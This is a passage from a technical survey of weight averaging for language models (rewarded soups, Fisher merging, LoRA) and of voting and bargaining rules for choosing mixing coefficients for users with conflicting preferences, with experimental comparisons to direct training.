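In the example, this gives (1×0 + 4×1)/5 = 0.8 for tone and (4×0 + 1×1)/5 = 0.2 for length. Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2022, uses the same formula with each model's Fisher information matrix as the curvature. This matrix measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to small changes in its weights. Rame and colleagues suggest combining Fisher merging with their own method, rewarded soups, because they attribute its losses to using the same coefficient for all of a model's weights.

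In 2026, Liu and colleagues connected Fisher merging to multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In this kind of training, a student model writes responses, and each specialist teacher corrects the student's probabilities on prompts from its own domain. The student minimises

$$\sum_d p_d\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_d}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_d)\big]$$

where $p_d$ is the weight of domain $d$ and $\mathcal{D}_d$ is its set of prompts. The theorem assumes that all the specialists lie in one connected region around the reference model, and that the divergences have bounded third derivatives there. The objective then equals

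$$\frac12\sum_d p_d\,(\theta-\theta_d)^\top F_d\,(\theta-\theta_d)$$

plus an error that grows with the cube of the largest distance between the student and a specialist. Here $F_d$ is the Fisher matrix of specialist $d$. The proof is short. Where the student and a teacher coincide, their KL divergence and its first derivatives are zero, and its second derivatives are the entries of $F_d$. The Fisher merge minimises the quadratic part exactly.

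If the teachers are users' ingredient models and all users send the same prompts, the ideal student is the geometric pool, which is also the target of direct training. Fisher merging therefore has the right target, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to a plain average in this case. The Fisher matrices differ only because the ingredient models differ, and correcting for this changes the result by about as much as the terms the theorem leaves out. The correction is better justified when users ask about different subjects, because their Fisher matrices then differ even if the updates are tiny.

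Nobody can compute the full correction for a large model, because the Fisher matrix for 3 billion parameters would have nine billion billion entries. Liu and colleagues instead chose one coefficient for each specialist's update vector, using the specialists' implicit rewards to estimate the curvature. One version minimises the average loss across domains, and a "minimax" version minimises the largest loss. They tested both versions on two benchmarks. Open-MOPD uses the three specialists described earlier, and G-OPD uses mathematics and programming specialists built from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

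| Average accuracy | Open-MOPD | G-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the specialists | 28.2% | 36.8% |
| Fisher coefficients, average loss | 31.9% | – |
| Minimax coefficients | 32.5% | 53.3% |
| Distilled student | 30.9% | 52.5% |
| Distilled student, extended recipe | – | 53.8% |

These results are good for a method that needs no further training, but they do not test whether different weights need different coefficients. On Open-MOPD, the Fisher coefficients were 0.53 for mathematics, 0.61 for programming and 0.82 for following instructions, and they did no better than a shared coefficient of 0.63, which scored 32.0%. On G-OPD, the minimax coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.675 and 0.666, so the large gain over an equal average, which uses 0.5 for each, must have come from adding more of both updates.

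It is also odd that an approximation to distillation beat distillation itself. When Liu and colleagues started from the minimax merge and continued with distillation, average accuracy fell to 30.9%. Programming got worse even while the student's divergence from the programming teacher stayed below 0.001 nats per token. They attribute this to interference between updates to shared weights. Small divergences can also add up, since 0.001 nats per token allows a total of 2 nats over a 2,000-token answer. Whatever the cause, accuracy is a poor measure of how closely either method reaches its stated target.

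### A proof that the optimum can lie elsewhere

Shi and colleagues proved that averaging can fail even when every ingredient model is exactly optimal under the KL penalty. They showed that for some finite set of responses, β, reference policy, set of rewards, preference weights and neural network, no average of the separate best policies' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted sum of penalised scores. The network only has to apply a softmax to some continuous function of its input. The theorem also covers many penalties other than the usual KL divergence.

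The counterexample for the KL penalty has three responses and three rewards, each giving 1 point to one response and 0 to the others. The reference policy is uniform and β is 1. The network has two layers, and the ingredient model for response $i$ uses only its $i$-th internal unit, with weights of 1 into and out of the unit. Averaging multiplies both weights by $\lambda_i$, so the logit of response $i$ becomes $\lambda_i^2$.

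With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, up to a shared constant. To produce these logits, the mixing coefficients would have to be at least 0, 0.58 and 0.82. Those minimums add up to about 1.39, so coefficients that sum to one can't produce the best policy.

The theorem shows that averaging does not always work, but the loss in this example is small. With λ = μ, the averaged model gives the three responses 27%, 30% and 42% of the time, compared with 23%, 32% and 45% for the best policy. The averaged model's penalised score is 0.365, the best policy's is 0.370 and the reference model's is 0.333, so averaging achieves about 87% of the possible gain.

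The failure also depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights each ingredient model uses. If all three had used the same internal unit and differed only in the weights coming out of it, averaging with λ = μ would have given exactly the best policy. Shi and colleagues note that in larger networks, too, averaging the weights of models that differ only in a linear final layer is equivalent to averaging their logits. The theorem does not require the models to be close to a common starting point, or show that ordinary training would produce weights that average badly. It is therefore little evidence of how often averaging fails in practice, but it does mean that claims that averaging works need experimental support.

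Another of their results is more troubling because it applies to any way of combining the ingredient models. Suppose Ines values a blunt answer at 1 and a warm one at −1, and Omar values them the other way round. Of two further answers, one is worth 0.5 to both users and the other is worth 0 to both. If training has no penalty, Ines's model always gives the blunt answer and Omar's always gives the warm one, regardless of which remaining answer is worth 0.5. The two models therefore contain no information about which answer is the compromise both users would accept, so no method of merging them can reliably find it.

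A KL penalty preserves that trace. With a uniform reference model and β at 0.1, Ines's model gives the good compromise about 0.7% as often as the blunt answer, and the worthless one about 0.005% as often. Geometric pooling can use this difference, but it depends on the relative frequencies of rare responses, which a network trained on limited data may not have learned accurately.

### Same behaviour, different weights

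Attention layers in a language model allow the same kind of mismatch as the shuffled networks mentioned earlier. These layers set how much each token draws on the others by multiplying a "query" computed from that token with "keys" computed from the rest. Shi and colleagues point out that reversing the signs of both the query and the key matrices leaves every product unchanged. If a developer averages a model equally with a copy that has these signs reversed, both matrices become zero and the layer can no longer give relevant tokens more weight. With coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, each matrix shrinks to half its size, so the products fall to a quarter of their original values.

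They showed this with two models trained for relevance and factuality. Reversing these signs in the last two layers of one model made averaging noticeably worse, even though it did not change that model's behaviour.

This failure is contrived for copies of one reference model, because ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes and is very unlikely to reverse the sign of a whole matrix. Such mismatches are a serious problem, however, for networks trained separately from scratch. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) describes "re-basin" methods, which rewrite one network in an equivalent form that lines up with the other. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) treats merging networks from different random seeds as harder than merging fine-tuned copies.

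LoRA brings a similar problem back, even with a shared reference model, because many pairs of factors give the same correction $BA$. In the smallest case, one user's factors are 1 and 1 and another's are −1 and −1. Both corrections equal 1, but averaging the factors separately gives 0 × 0 = 0. In general, the error from averaging two users' factors separately is

$$\tfrac12(B_1A_1+B_2A_2) - \tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac14(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$$

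The error disappears if the users' corrections share either factor, so a developer could freeze one factor at the same values in every training run. The developer could also average the products instead. For two rank-16 corrections, this gives a matrix of rank up to 32, which the developer can add directly to the model's weights.

### How far the models have moved

Every approximation above becomes less reliable as the ingredient models move further from their shared starting point. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an error bound for averaging two models equally, and the bound tightens as the distance between them shrinks. It calls a shared pre-trained starting point the most important condition for connectivity in language models.

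Rame and colleagues checked whether longer training breaks the connection. They doubled the number of passes through the training data, from two to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for image captions, and the averages still performed well. They concluded that a shared starting point is the only condition needed. One doubling is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the summarisation models used LoRA and a KL penalty, which both restrict how far training can move a model.

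*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between LoRA models rose with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the paper's reference duration, when the models had heavily overfitted their data. The paper suggests that LoRA's low rank keeps the models in the same region, and that the noise each model has learned does more to harm merging. Still, if the loss is the usual log loss per token, a rise of 0.35 means about 30% less probability on the correct token, which a user would probably notice.

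Even without a barrier, longer training can produce models that merge less well. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate the merged model's error on the training data from its additional error on new data. More fine-tuning steps and higher learning rates reduce the first, but the paper's bound on the second grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the learning rate. Performance should therefore rise and then fall as training continues, and they report this pattern in thousands of fine-tuned image classifiers across 20 tasks. The theory also assumes a limit on how much the tasks differ, and image classification tasks differ less than preferences for opposite answers to the same prompt.

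These difficulties are likely to occur together when users have opposed preferences. Rame and colleagues expect models trained on opposed rewards to end up further apart, which may break linear mode connectivity. They also expect the rewards' curvatures to differ more, which loosens their bound. They propose training one model directly on a mixture of the rewards, then either adding it as an extra ingredient or starting the separate training runs from it. In the example with tone and length, an extra ingredient at (0.8, 0.2) would solve the problem, but the developer would have to choose the preference weights before training, which rewarded soups were meant to avoid.

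## Choosing the mixing coefficients on behalf of a group

A developer with two ingredient models can produce an averaged model for each λ between 0 and 1. A group that must share one of these models needs a rule for choosing λ, and rules that all sound fair can lead to very different models.

### Four rules on one menu

Suppose 70% of users share Ines's preferences and 30% share Omar's. As in the first hill example, their ingredient models are one unit apart and Omar's reward falls four times as steeply as Ines's. The reference model is one unit from each ingredient model. If λ is the coefficient on Omar's model, the two types of user gain, relative to the reference model,

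$$g_{\text{Ines}} = 1-\lambda^2, \qquad g_{\text{Omar}} = 4\big(1-(1-\lambda)^2\big)$$

The table gives each type's gain as a share of what its own model would provide.

| Rule | λ on Omar's model | Ines's type | Omar's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients in proportion to group size | 0.30 | 91% | 51% |
| Max-min, comparing gains over the reference model | 0.13 | 98% | 25% |
| Max-min, comparing losses relative to one's own model | 0.67 | 56% | 89% |
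| Product of gains (Nash), one factor per person | 0.38 | 86% | 61% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Setting coefficients by group size is easy and requires no measurement of rewards, but it does not maximise the size-weighted sum of rewards. A λ of 0.63 would maximise that sum. The best mixing coefficient differs from Omar's preference weight because his reward is steeper.

The max-min rule chooses a different λ depending on whether the developer compares the two types by their gains or their losses. Ines's type can gain at most 1 and Omar's up to 4, so when the developer compares gains, Ines's type counts as worse off on most of the menu and the rule chooses λ = 0.13. When the developer compares losses, Omar's type counts as worse off on most of the menu and λ rises to 0.67.

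*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines a bargaining problem as a set of attainable utilities and a disagreement point, which is what everyone gets if they fail to agree. John Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. Here the reference model can serve as that point. Multiplying one person's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) points out that a plain sum lacks this protection against people who report inflated numbers. The unknown constant in each user's reward also cancels, because a gain is a difference between two of that user's rewards. Once someone has chosen the disagreement point, the product rule therefore no longer needs the common zero whose absence led Shirali and colleagues to exclude it.

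The choice of reference model affects the product rule's result. If people of Ines's type would lose only half as much by keeping the reference model, they would have less to gain from an agreement, and the product rule would lower λ from 0.38 to 0.28. If the reference model lay exactly midway between the two ingredient models, the even average would be the reference model itself, and every other average would leave somebody worse off than the reference model would, so the product rule could not offer an improvement.

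Nash's solution also requires the set of attainable utilities to be convex. The utilities attainable with averaged models may not form a convex set, but a developer can make the set convex by allowing a random choice between averaged models for each request.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of rules that includes three familiar ones:

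$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At α = 0, $W_\alpha$ is the mean. As α approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the product, and as α grows without limit, it becomes max-min. Researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model draft 16 consensus statements on a political question, predicted how much each member of a small group would agree with each draft, and picked the draft with the highest $W_\alpha$. In an additional experiment with human raters, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement. One possible reason is that all the drafts were attempts at consensus, whereas averaged models range from one group's favourite to the other's. In the simulations of *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), where users wanted different options, maximising the average produced more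 inequality as the majority grew, but algorithms based on the Nash product did not have this problem.

### Voting on a single coefficient

A vote over λ can avoid the cycles described earlier if users have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each user has one favourite value of λ and likes the model steadily less as λ moves away from it in either direction. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black, writing in 1948, with showing that the median of the voters' favourites beats every other option in a head-to-head vote under this condition. If someone proposes a higher λ, it will be opposed by the median voter and everyone with a lower favourite, who together make up at least half the group.

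Suppose three users' favourite values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean is 0.433 and the median is 0.3. If each user's loss is the distance from their favourite, the max-min rule gives 0.5, halfway between the extremes.

The middle user can lower the mean to 0.333 by reporting 0 instead of 0.3. Under the median rule, the same lie would move the result to 0.1, which is further from what that user wants. The other two users can't gain by lying under the median rule either. The user at 0.9 changes nothing by reporting 1, and could move the median only by reporting less than 0.3, which would lower it. The middle user can also manipulate the max-min rule, moving the result from 0.5 to 0.45 by reporting 0.

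Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that every truthful, anonymous and efficient rule based on reported favourites is a median, possibly with some fixed ballots added to the users' own. The fixed ballots can protect a minority. In the table, 70% of users want λ = 0, so the plain median is 0 and users like Omar get nothing. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, describe a version that spreads the fixed ballots, which they call phantoms, evenly between 0 and 1. If seven of ten users want 0 and three want 1, the result is 0.3, the same as under the group-size rule. If three users want 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the result is 0.333. For two options, this is the only truthful, anonymous and continuous rule that divides the total in proportion to support when each user wants only one of the options.

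A developer can measure rewards along the line to check whether users' preferences over λ are single-peaked. They are in the hill model, but the first working hypothesis of Rame and colleagues does not guarantee it. A user's reward could be 0.5 at both ends of the line, 0.8 at one third and two thirds, and 0.6 in the middle. This reward never falls below the expected reward of a lottery over the ingredients, but it has two peaks.

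Few users could say which mixing coefficients they prefer, so *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers them from choices between pairs of outputs. The method estimates how much weight a user, or a group with shared preferences, gives to each reward, and uses the estimates to mix the ingredient models. After 100 choices by each simulated user, the resulting models beat an equal average in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are the best mixing coefficients only if preference weights and mixing coefficients coincide. If a group disagrees, the method could estimate each member's preferred coefficients for use as a ballot, but fitting one set of weights to everyone's choices would bring back the pooling problem.

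### Three or more ingredient models

With three ingredient models, each user would report three coefficients that sum to one. The mean coefficients also sum to one, but the medians generally do not. If the reports are (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), the medians are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to 1.1.

Rescaling the medians makes lying worthwhile again. Suppose two users report (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a third wants (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If the third user reports honestly, the rescaled medians are about (0.36, 0.45, 0.18), which differ from that user's ideal by a total of 0.11. Reporting (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) instead reduces the total to 0.05.

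Freeman and colleagues solve the problem for budgets, where voters propose how to divide money among several uses. They add the same phantom ballots to every use and raise the phantoms' values together until the medians sum to one. In their "independent markets" version, the phantoms for three voters are 0, $t$, 2$t$ and 3$t$. For the reports that gave a total of 1.1, the medians sum to one at $t$ = 0.2, giving (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). No voter can gain by lying under any rule of this kind. If each voter wants all the money to go to a single use, the independent markets version also divides it in proportion to the number of voters backing each use.

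However, it can return a budget that every voter likes less than another possible one. If two voters want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Only one rule in the class always avoids this, and it heavily favours majorities. If 100 voters want everything spent on one project and 99 want everything spent on another, the first project gets the whole budget. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) later introduced truthful rules outside this class, but showed that the known limits on fairness also apply to those that are continuous and treat voters and alternatives symmetrically.

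This theory is about budgets, and its proofs assume that a voter's dissatisfaction is the sum of the absolute differences between the chosen budget and the voter's ideal. Users of an averaged model care about its answers, so their dissatisfaction need not follow this formula. If two of three ingredient models behave almost identically, moving weight between those two makes hardly any difference to anyone, but the formula treats the change as if the models were very different. The guarantee of truthfulness therefore doesn't carry over to mixing coefficients without separate evidence about how users' satisfaction varies with them.

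Majority voting also becomes less reliable when options differ in more than one dimension. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result does not extend to this case. They give conditions under which the option preferred by the mean voter cannot lose if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win. This supports averaging reported coefficients, provided people report honestly.

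Researchers have also applied medians to the rewards themselves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a set of reward parameters for each annotator, takes the median of each parameter, and shows that this method is approximately truthful under its assumptions. The result depends on what annotators want. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), annotators want the system to adopt their own report, so they have a reason to guess where the median will be, and they all end up reporting the same number, whatever they believe.

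### Max-min in direct training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the max-min rule during training instead of choosing from a menu. They begin with a theorem about fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons. If $\phi^*$ are the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u$ those of group $u$'s own, then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

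Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population and $D$ limits the size of the reward model's features. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choices, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The mismatch is therefore larger for small and unusual groups. Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a lower bound on how much worse, by group $u$'s standards, a policy trained on the pooled reward is than one trained for that group alone.

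Calling this theorem an impossibility result for a single reward is too strong. It compares a shared model with a group's own ideal model, and no shared model, even one trained by max-min, can match the ideals of two groups that disagree. A max-min policy that is Pareto-optimal also maximises some weighted sum of the groups' penalised scores, so training on a single reward with the right preference weights would lead to the same policy. The theorem is better evidence against fitting a reward to pooled comparisons than against using a single reward.

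The algorithm first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats. It then trains the policy in small steps. Before each step, it checks which group has the lowest expected reward, then trains the policy to increase that group's reward.

In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. Each group was largely indifferent to what the other wanted, so satisfying both required little compromise.

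The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 imitated users from Jang and colleagues' three pairs of opposed groups. For one pair, a pooled reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices correctly when the groups were the same size. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when that group was ten times as large. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, averaged over the three pairs.

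| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gain for the second group over the ten-to-one pooled model is more convincing. But Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a policy on the plain average of the two learned rewards, so some or all of the gain may have come from learning the groups' rewards separately rather than from max-min.

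Max-min can also neglect everyone except the worst-off group. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead gives every group some weight and increases it for groups whose recent rewards have been low. Because the weights and rewards all lie between 0 and 1, its formula is close to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. On two sets of survey questions, with models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, the method raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most settings it gave a higher overall score than max-min.

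A developer with averaged models can apply max-min without further training by scoring models along the line with each group's reward and keeping the one whose lowest group score is highest. This takes little compute, but the best compromise may not be on the line, as in the earlier example with tone and length.

### A jury of learned rewards

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes letting models of individual people vote on each response. The pipeline first learns a few basis rewards that everyone shares, then describes each person by the weight they give each one. For a given question, a language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer collects comparisons from new people and fits only their weights on the existing basis rewards.

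In the experiments, Freedman draws jurors at random, taking equal numbers from each period when a jury covers several. The fitted weights describe what a juror cares about. They give no extra voting power, because every juror casts one ranking, and multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten leaves that ranking unchanged. This removes the hidden influence that larger rewards have in weight averaging, but it also discards real differences in need, as in the Pell Grant example. Taking equal numbers from each period is also a choice of preference weights, and it gives the sixteenth century a third of the seats on the experiment's mixed jury.

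The experiment simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values that Freedman specified by hand along six moral dimensions. The fitted rewards ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true rewards. For each of three questions, 200 juries of 30 voted under four rules. When the jurors came from one century, the same response won most often under all four rules in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, this happened for only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting usually picked one response, while Borda and Copeland usually picked another. The usual winner won only 55% to 67% of the jury draws, so the result also depended on which jurors served.

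Freedman also analyses a jury that keeps everyone recruited in the last ω periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

A longer window tends to reduce sampling error by enlarging the jury, but it retains older opinions. The bound applies to the distribution of values, so it does not limit how often the jury picks a different response than the population would. In a close vote, a small difference in values can change the winner.

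The same jury could vote on a menu of averaged models. If the menu had twenty settings near λ = 0.3 and two near 0.7, the near-duplicates could change a Borda result. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, because adding a near-duplicate does not change the outcome.

### Errors in the measured rewards

Errors in measured rewards affect any rule that uses them, and some rules magnify those errors. If a developer averages the rewards of ten groups, an error of 0.5 in one group's reward changes the average by 0.05. Under max-min, the same error can make that group look worst off, and the rule then considers only that group's reward. Small groups are most at risk because they usually supply the least data. Errors that multiply a group's rewards by a constant don't change the product rule's choice, but the rule is very sensitive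 to small errors when a group gains almost nothing, because it depends on the percentage change in the gain.

If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data may not determine what a rule should choose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under suitable assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three responses can supply the missing information.

Testing a rule with the same rewards that guided it can also hide errors. Srewa and colleagues score their trained models against the predictions of the system that supplied the training rewards, so a mistake about what a group wants would affect both training and evaluation. A developer can avoid this by asking members of each group to compare answers from several averaged models. This takes more human effort, but the developer already has the models and doesn't need to retrain them.

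## Experiments comparing averaged models with direct training

To test whether averaging matches the results of direct training, researchers average the separately trained models at several mixing coefficients, train other models directly on the weighted sum of rewards, and score them all the same way. Training the direct models takes the most compute, so some comparisons include only one, trained with equal preference weights.

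### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, to follow instructions. They then trained LoRA corrections to it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a KL penalty. The tasks were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as a general assistant. Each task had two reward models, and one version of the assistant task had four. In the two-reward tasks, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the ingredient models' scores, as the first working hypothesis requires.

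For both kinds of summary, they also trained models directly at a range of preference weights and compared the two fronts by hypervolume. They define this as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better, the reverse of the SURF experiment. They made the same comparison with a network that captions photographs, using BLEU-1 and ROUGE as the two rewards. Both measure how many words a caption shares with human-written ones, but BLEU-1 favours precision and ROUGE favours completeness.

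| Hypervolume (lower is better) | Averaged weights | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging was about 8% worse than direct training on news and 1% better on Reddit. These figures have no error margins, so the Reddit result is best read as a tie.

On the other language tasks, the only directly trained model used equal preference weights. The front of averaged models passed through its scores, which supports the second working hypothesis, but only for that weighting. These tasks also test only mild disagreement, because all of their reward models score whether an answer is adequate, and most come from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The reward models differ in architecture and training, but the ingredient models trained on them still have similar aims.

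The caption experiment also tested whether the mixing coefficient λ can simply be set to the preference weight μ. This came close to the best result for whatever balance of BLEU-1 and ROUGE a user wanted.

Averaging also required fewer training runs. Rame and colleagues imagined users whose preference weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of whom picks the best available model. Averages of two ingredient models served these users better than two directly trained models did, and direct training needed many more runs to match them. A group that must share one model benefits less, because once it has agreed on its preference weights, direct training takes a single run, while averaging takes one run for every reward.

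### Similar rewards and opposed rewards

Averaging did best against direct training when the rewards were similar. For captions, Rame and colleagues found that averaging clearly beat direct training when they paired ROUGE with BLEU-4, which counts shared four-word sequences and behaves much like ROUGE. Direct training did better when they paired BLEU-1 with METEOR, a measure that accepts synonyms. Training on METEOR alone had lowered the captions' scores on the other measures.

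They saw the same pattern in image generation. With two reward models for aesthetic quality, the averaged models had a better Pareto front than direct training. Giving 10% or 20% of the weight to the model trained on the second reward raised the first reward above what the first model achieved alone. But when they added a third reward, for images that a filter rates as safe, direct training scored higher. They suggest that the filter flags low-quality images less often, so the safety reward conflicts with the aesthetic ones.

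Direct training also did slightly better at teaching a simulated humanoid to run. One reward was for speed alone, and the other subtracted a penalty for forceful movements.

These are only a few cases, and rewards can differ without conflicting. Still, the pattern is unfavourable for groups that disagree, since their rewards would differ more than two measures of caption quality do.

Another caption experiment by Rame and colleagues counts against the second hypothesis. They trained one model directly on equal parts BLEU-1 and ROUGE, then averaged its weights with those of each of the two ingredient models. This gave a better front than averaging the two ingredients alone, which could not happen if those averages already covered the Pareto front. Averaging the caption models' predictions also gave better results than averaging their weights, but it doubled the computation needed to run the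 system.

### Why averaging can beat direct training

When an averaged model achieves a higher weighted sum of rewards than a model trained directly on that sum, the direct training must have failed to maximize it. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging also cancels some of the random variation between training runs, as model soups do. In the captioning task, averaging two models trained on the same reward did mostly reduce variance, and reached only a small part of the Pareto front.

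Studies of models trained for different skills report similar gains. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) compared merging a safety model and a general-purpose model with training one model on both kinds of data. A plain weighted average improved general performance by 8.6% over mixed training. In *Merge to Mix* (2025), merged image classifiers were on average 6.3% more accurate than classifiers trained on mixed data. However, mixing datasets differs from adding rewards, and neither experiment tested whether a model could satisfy people who want opposite answers to the same prompt.

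An averaged model can also match direct training because neither improves on the starting model. Rame and colleagues trained three models to locate objects in pictures, one each for small, medium and large objects. Direct training on all three rewards left performance about where it had started, and an equal average of the three specialists only matched the starting model.

Direct training with fixed reward weights is a useful baseline, but other training methods can outperform it. Lu and colleagues tested a version of their method that adjusts the reward weights during training according to the objectives' gradients. With two of three training algorithms, it produced better Pareto fronts than fixed reward weights did. *UC-MOA* (2025) compared rewarded soups with single models trained to follow whatever balance of rewards the user requests. On four pairs of objectives with Llama 2, the single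 models reached better trade-offs than rewarded soups.

### Filling the gaps between trained compromises

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested averaging on helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict because the most cautious answer may be of little use. They used MODPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for two objectives. It learns helpfulness from pairs of responses and harmlessness from a separate reward model.

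For each pair, let $d$ be the implicit reward of the more helpful response minus that of the other, and let $m$ be the same difference in the harmlessness reward. With a preference weight μ on helpfulness, MODPO fits the helpfulness choices using

$$z = \frac{\beta d-(1-\mu)m}{\mu}$$

in place of the usual difference in reward. At a perfect fit, $z$ is the difference in helpfulness reward, so $\beta d = \mu z + (1-\mu)m$. The trained model's implicit reward, multiplied by β, is then the weighted sum of the two rewards, as in direct training by reinforcement learning.

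The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, at preference weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At each weight halfway between two of these, they averaged the two neighbouring models equally and compared the result with a model trained directly at that weight. They also tested the nearest trained model without averaging, either from these six or from a set of three trained at 0, 0.5 and 1. Two reward models scored the answers, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

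| Mean gap from the directly trained model | Helpfulness | Harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Nearest model, fine set | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Nearest model, coarse set | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |

In five of ten comparisons (two scores at each of five preference weights), the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the averaged and directly trained models included zero. The largest gap in helpfulness was 2.06, at a preference weight of 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez note that failing to detect a difference does not establish that the models are equivalent. They conclude that averaging can produce compromise models with little compute but does not reliably reproduce the results of direct training.

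The gaps are absolute differences, which count a better model and a worse one alike. The scores themselves look more favourable to averaging.

| Weight on helpfulness | Direct: helpfulness | Direct: harm | Averaged: helpfulness | Averaged: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | −0.90 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 1.41 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 3.51 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
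| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 6.81 | 12.42 |

At a preference weight of 0.9, the averaged model was much more helpful than the directly trained model and only slightly more harmful. If we multiply the helpfulness and harm scores by the preference weights and count harm as negative, the averaged model scores higher at every weight except 0.5, where it scores 0.05 lower. This calculation is rough because the scoring models' scales differ from those of the rewards used in training.

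The directly trained models were an unreliable standard for comparison. The model trained at 0.8 was both more helpful and less harmful than the one trained at 0.9, and the same was true of 0.6 against 0.7 and of 0.2 against 0.1. With only one training run per weight, it is impossible to tell how much of each gap between the averaged and direct models came from averaging and how much from an unlucky direct run.

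### Why neighbours are an easier test

Rewarded soups average models from opposite ends of the range of preference weights, each trained on a single reward. This experiment instead averaged neighbouring models, whose preference weights were only 0.2 apart. For the averages at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, both models had been trained on both objectives, so training had already produced most of the compromise. For those at 0.1 and 0.9, only one model had been trained on both, and the other had been trained on a single objective.

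In the earlier example of Ines and Omar, who disagree about tone and length, averaging their own ingredient models gives each of them a reward of −1.25, while the best compromise gives −0.8. If the developer instead directly trains two models, with preference weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on Omar's reward, and averages those, each user gets −0.8003. Almost all of the loss disappears because the path of best compromises, though curved, is nearly straight over a short stretch.

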